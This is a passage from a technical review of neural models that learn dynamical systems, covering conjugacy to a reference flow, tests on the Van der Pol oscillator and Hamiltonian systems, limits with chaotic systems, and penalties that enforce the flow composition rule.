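P exp(At) = exp(Bt) P for every t.

Hence B = PAP⁻¹, and the two matrices have the same eigenvalues, so no choice of H can change a rate of growth, decay or rotation at an equilibrium.

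A cycle of the true flow and its image in the reference flow also have the same period, because if a state returns after a time T, its image does too. Their Floquet exponents, the average rates at which small deviations from the cycle grow or decay, are the same. In the plane, H preserves the direction of rotation if its determinant is positive, as it is for all the networks He trains.

These rules require H and its inverse to be smooth. In the logistic example, the formula Y = y·|y| turns decay at rate 1 into decay at rate 2, but it doesn't meet this requirement. Its slope is zero at the equilibrium y = 0, so its inverse has infinite slope there. The formula still causes trouble in training, because a smooth network can approximate it everywhere except very close to the equilibrium.

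The reference therefore needs adjustable parameters for all these quantities. A frictionless pendulum, for example, swings more slowly at larger amplitudes, so He let the reference's frequency depend on amplitude. The average forecast error over 30 time units was 0.042, compared with 1.8 for a reference with one fixed frequency.

### A reference that cannot fit the Van der Pol oscillator

He's main example is the Van der Pol oscillator with its damping parameter set to 1.5. The equilibrium has eigenvalues 0.750 ± 0.661i, and the cycle has period 7.10 and Floquet exponent −1.684. The simplest reference with an unstable equilibrium inside an attracting cycle is, in polar coordinates,

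r′ = r(λ − r²), θ′ = ω.

Its equilibrium has eigenvalues λ ± iω, and its cycle has period 2π/ω and Floquet exponent −2λ. Matching the equilibrium requires λ = 0.750 and ω = 0.661. The cycle then has period 9.50 and exponent −1.500, but both values are wrong. The phase portrait has the right shape, but the two parameters λ and ω cannot match four independent numbers, namely the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvalues, the period and the Floquet exponent.

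He's replacement lets the squared radius s and the angle θ obey

s′ = h(s), θ′ = w(s),

where h is zero at the equilibrium and on the cycle. The slopes of h at these two places set the growth rate and the Floquet exponent, and the values of w set the two frequencies. All four can vary independently, and the solution requires only one-dimensional integrals.

### Results with known equations

The most reliable of He's results are for systems whose equations were available for training. The training compared the model's rate of change with the true rate at sampled states, and He repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

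The first system has three variables and an attracting equilibrium with eigenvalues −0.5 ± 2i and −1. The reference was a linear flow with a full trainable matrix. In all three runs, every learned eigenvalue was within 0.0083 of the true one. For a similar system with six variables, the largest relative error was 2.3 percent.

These results depended on how He measured the error. Near an equilibrium all rates of change are small, so wrong eigenvalues there add little to an ordinary squared error. In the three-variable system, an earlier version learned a rotation rate of 0.84 instead of 2. A sharp distortion of the coordinates within 0.01 of the equilibrium hid the mismatch, and that region contained about one in two million of the uniformly sampled states. He solved the problem by dividing the error by the size of the true rate of change, sampling many more states near the equilibrium and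 penalising any distortion at the equilibrium. In six dimensions, the models trained with and without these changes differed by about 20 percent in ordinary training error, but by a factor of about nine in forecast error.

For the third system, which was Hamiltonian, he took two independent oscillators with nonlinear springs and mixed their four coordinates with a known symplectic map. For each oscillator, the model had to recover the action (the area its orbit encloses, divided by 2π) and the frequency as a function of the action. With a symplectic network as H, the median errors in the three runs were at most 0.09 percent for the frequencies and 0.22 percent for the actions. An ordinary coupling network also learned the frequencies to within 0.3 percent, but its actions were wrong by 10 and 27 percent. This agrees with the theory, because every smooth conjugacy preserves frequencies but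 only a symplectic one has to preserve the actions.

These experiments show that the model can represent and solve known equations. They are weaker evidence that it can learn a system from measurements.

### Where the method did worse

On the simplest system, an ordinary network did better than the conjugate model within the times it was trained on. The system has two equations in which one variable always increases, so no state ever recurs and a steady translation can serve as the reference. The conjugate model had an average error of 0.0051 over 2.5 time units and took 103 minutes to train. The ordinary network, which took time as an input and was trained for times up to 1.5, had an error of 0.00063 within that horizon, about an eighth as large, and trained in 9 minutes. Over the full 2.5 units, its error was 0.0083 and growing. This comparison used a single seed.

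Learning the Van der Pol oscillator from data alone was even harder. He used 40 noisy trajectories and reached the final configuration after six earlier runs. The reference started with parameters estimated directly from the data.

| Quantity | True value | Estimate before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rate at the equilibrium | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.738 |
| Frequency at the equilibrium | 0.661 | 0.647 | 0.743 |
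| Frequency of the cycle | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| Floquet exponent | −1.684 | −1.599 | −1.400 |

Training increased the error in the Floquet exponent from 5 percent to 17 percent. The error hardly affects forecasts on the cycle, but it matters for reconstructing the past. In one period, the true system shrinks a deviation from the cycle by a factor of about 155,000, while the learned exponent gives a factor of about 21,000. The model would therefore understate by a factor of seven how much stepping back one period magnifies measurement errors.

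To find the cause, He fixed all four parameters at their true values and trained only H. This model fitted the short stretches of data worse than the one with wrong parameters. He concludes that the coupling network is not expressive enough for this cycle, so training settles on a wrong exponent that allows an easier change of coordinates. The run does not show whether the network is too limited or training failed to find the right weights. In either case, the model that fitted the data better had a less accurate exponent, and He recommends keeping the initial estimates fixed.

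### The price of a fixed phase portrait

The model's equilibria, cycles and basins are smoothly deformed copies of those in the reference. If the reference has no cycles, the model therefore can't acquire a false one like the cycle that Lu and Tsai's neural ODE learned for the Lotka–Volterra equations. The model also can't represent anything that the reference lacks. The logistic equation has equilibria at 0 and 1, but a one-dimensional linear reference with a nonzero rate has only one equilibrium, so no conjugacy with it can reproduce both. Lorenz's two-variable system, which has two attracting equilibria, would need a richer reference or a separate model for each basin.

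Even the protection against false equilibria depends on where H puts the true ones. He trained one model on a saddle but started with a reference whose equilibrium attracts states from every direction. Training moved the equilibrium to (21.8, −0.1), far outside the training box, without changing its type, and the model matched the rates of change inside the box to within 8 percent. The model was an exact flow but had no equilibrium where the real system has one. Fixing the equilibrium's position and the Jacobian of H there solved the problem. A model of the dissolving copper would also need a reference whose steady state gives way to a cycle as the voltage changes.

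A model that uses a linear flow as its reference cannot be chaotic. On a bounded set that a linear flow maps onto itself, every motion is a sum of steady oscillations, and the distance between two trajectories never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value. A smooth conjugacy preserves this property on a closed, bounded set. He writes that chaotic attractors are not conjugate to any flow with an explicit formula and that the method is not meant for them.

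The clock that Bizzi and colleagues add avoids this only for a limited time. Small differences on the Lorenz attractor grow on average by a factor of about e^0.9 per time unit, so a forecast of 20 units would require slopes of more than 60 million in the coordinate change. The reference could instead be a chaotic system integrated numerically, but its nearby trajectories would have to separate at the same rates as those of the real system, and solver errors would return.

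There is little evidence either way in high dimensions, because he tested nothing with more than six variables. A full linear reference for the 128 by 128 Allen–Cahn fields would have 268 million matrix entries, and H would have to place thousands of rates correctly. Compressing the fields first would make the reference smaller but discard information, so the full model would no longer be invertible. Bizzi and colleagues tried replacing exactly invertible networks with autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct their input, but could not get the training to converge.

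### Penalising violations of the composition rule

A softer approach keeps an ordinary network G(t, x), with time as an input, and adds a penalty to the training error whenever one long step disagrees with two shorter ones:

|G(s + t, x) − G(t, G(s, x))|².

*Semi-supervised Learning of Partial Differential Operators and Dynamical Flows* (2022) already included such a term. The term requires no reference flow, so it does not restrict the phase portrait and applies to chaotic and high-dimensional systems.

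In *Recovering Physical Dynamics from Discrete Observations via Intrinsic Differential Consistency*, Luo and Perrault (2026) also use the disagreement after training to decide how long a step the model can safely take. On a simulated diffusion–reaction system, their method's rollout error was 0.009, compared with 0.014 for the next best method and 0.070 for a neural ODE. On shallow-water waves, when the models had to choose their own intermediate steps, the neural ODE's error was 0.008 and their method's was 0.095, though the neural ODE needed more than twice as many network evaluations.

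Luo and Perrault attribute the poor result on waves to a limitation of the penalty. A model that rotates 5 percent too fast satisfies the composition rule exactly, yet it is half a turn ahead after ten turns. They suggest that also running the model backwards in the penalty might reveal the wrong frequency. The backward run would have to start from a measured state, because a rotation at the wrong frequency satisfies the composition rule in both directions.

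A penalty on forward steps does not guarantee invertibility either. Consider

G(t, (x, y)) = (e^(−t)x, 0)

for every t at least as long as the shortest training step. Two steps always agree with one long step, so the penalty is zero, but the model discards y completely. Training also enforces the rule only approximately and only near the training data. A small, steep ripple can still fold the map at almost no cost.

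Requiring backward steps to undo forward ones would address the loss of y, but it made Luo and Perrault's forecasts worse on the diffusion–reaction system and made little difference on a wave equation without friction. They conclude that reversibility is the wrong constraint for dissipative systems. However, the exact flow of a smooth dissipative equation in finitely many variables is still invertible, so the forecasts may have worsened because an accurate backward step requires very large slopes.

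The same disagreement can be used to test a trained model rather than to train it. In *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, Shikhman (2026) trained small networks on the heat equation and on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Across all tests, violations of the composition rule had a rank correlation of 0.635 with rollout error. When each combination of equation and network was considered separately, on data similar to the training data, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.59, so part of the overall figure probably reflects differences between the models and test conditions. Adding the penalty to the training did not reliably reduce the violations or the rollout error. Shikhman treats a large violation as a warning but does not take a small one as proof of accuracy, because a model can satisfy the composition rule while solving the wrong equation.

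For short steps, the test is least sensitive to an error in the rate of change. If the model is x + hg(x) with a wrong rate g, its one-step error is proportional to h, but one step of 2h and two steps of h differ only by about h²g′g because the terms proportional to h cancel. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) derives this cancellation for models that cannot represent the true vector field exactly, and concludes that for such models the test checks at best whether the learned map behaves like some flow.

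In *Physics is the Best Teacher*, Chiang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty on five chaotic systems, including Lorenz's. After five Lyapunov times, the average relative error was 0.46 with or without the penalty. Using the governing equations to supply the true rates of change during training lowered the error to 0.28. Chiang and colleagues explain that a consistency condition only requires the model to be the flow of some vector field, while the equations specify which one. A network trained on data alone to predict the rate of change over short steps reached 0.27, but needed ten times as many evaluations per forecast.
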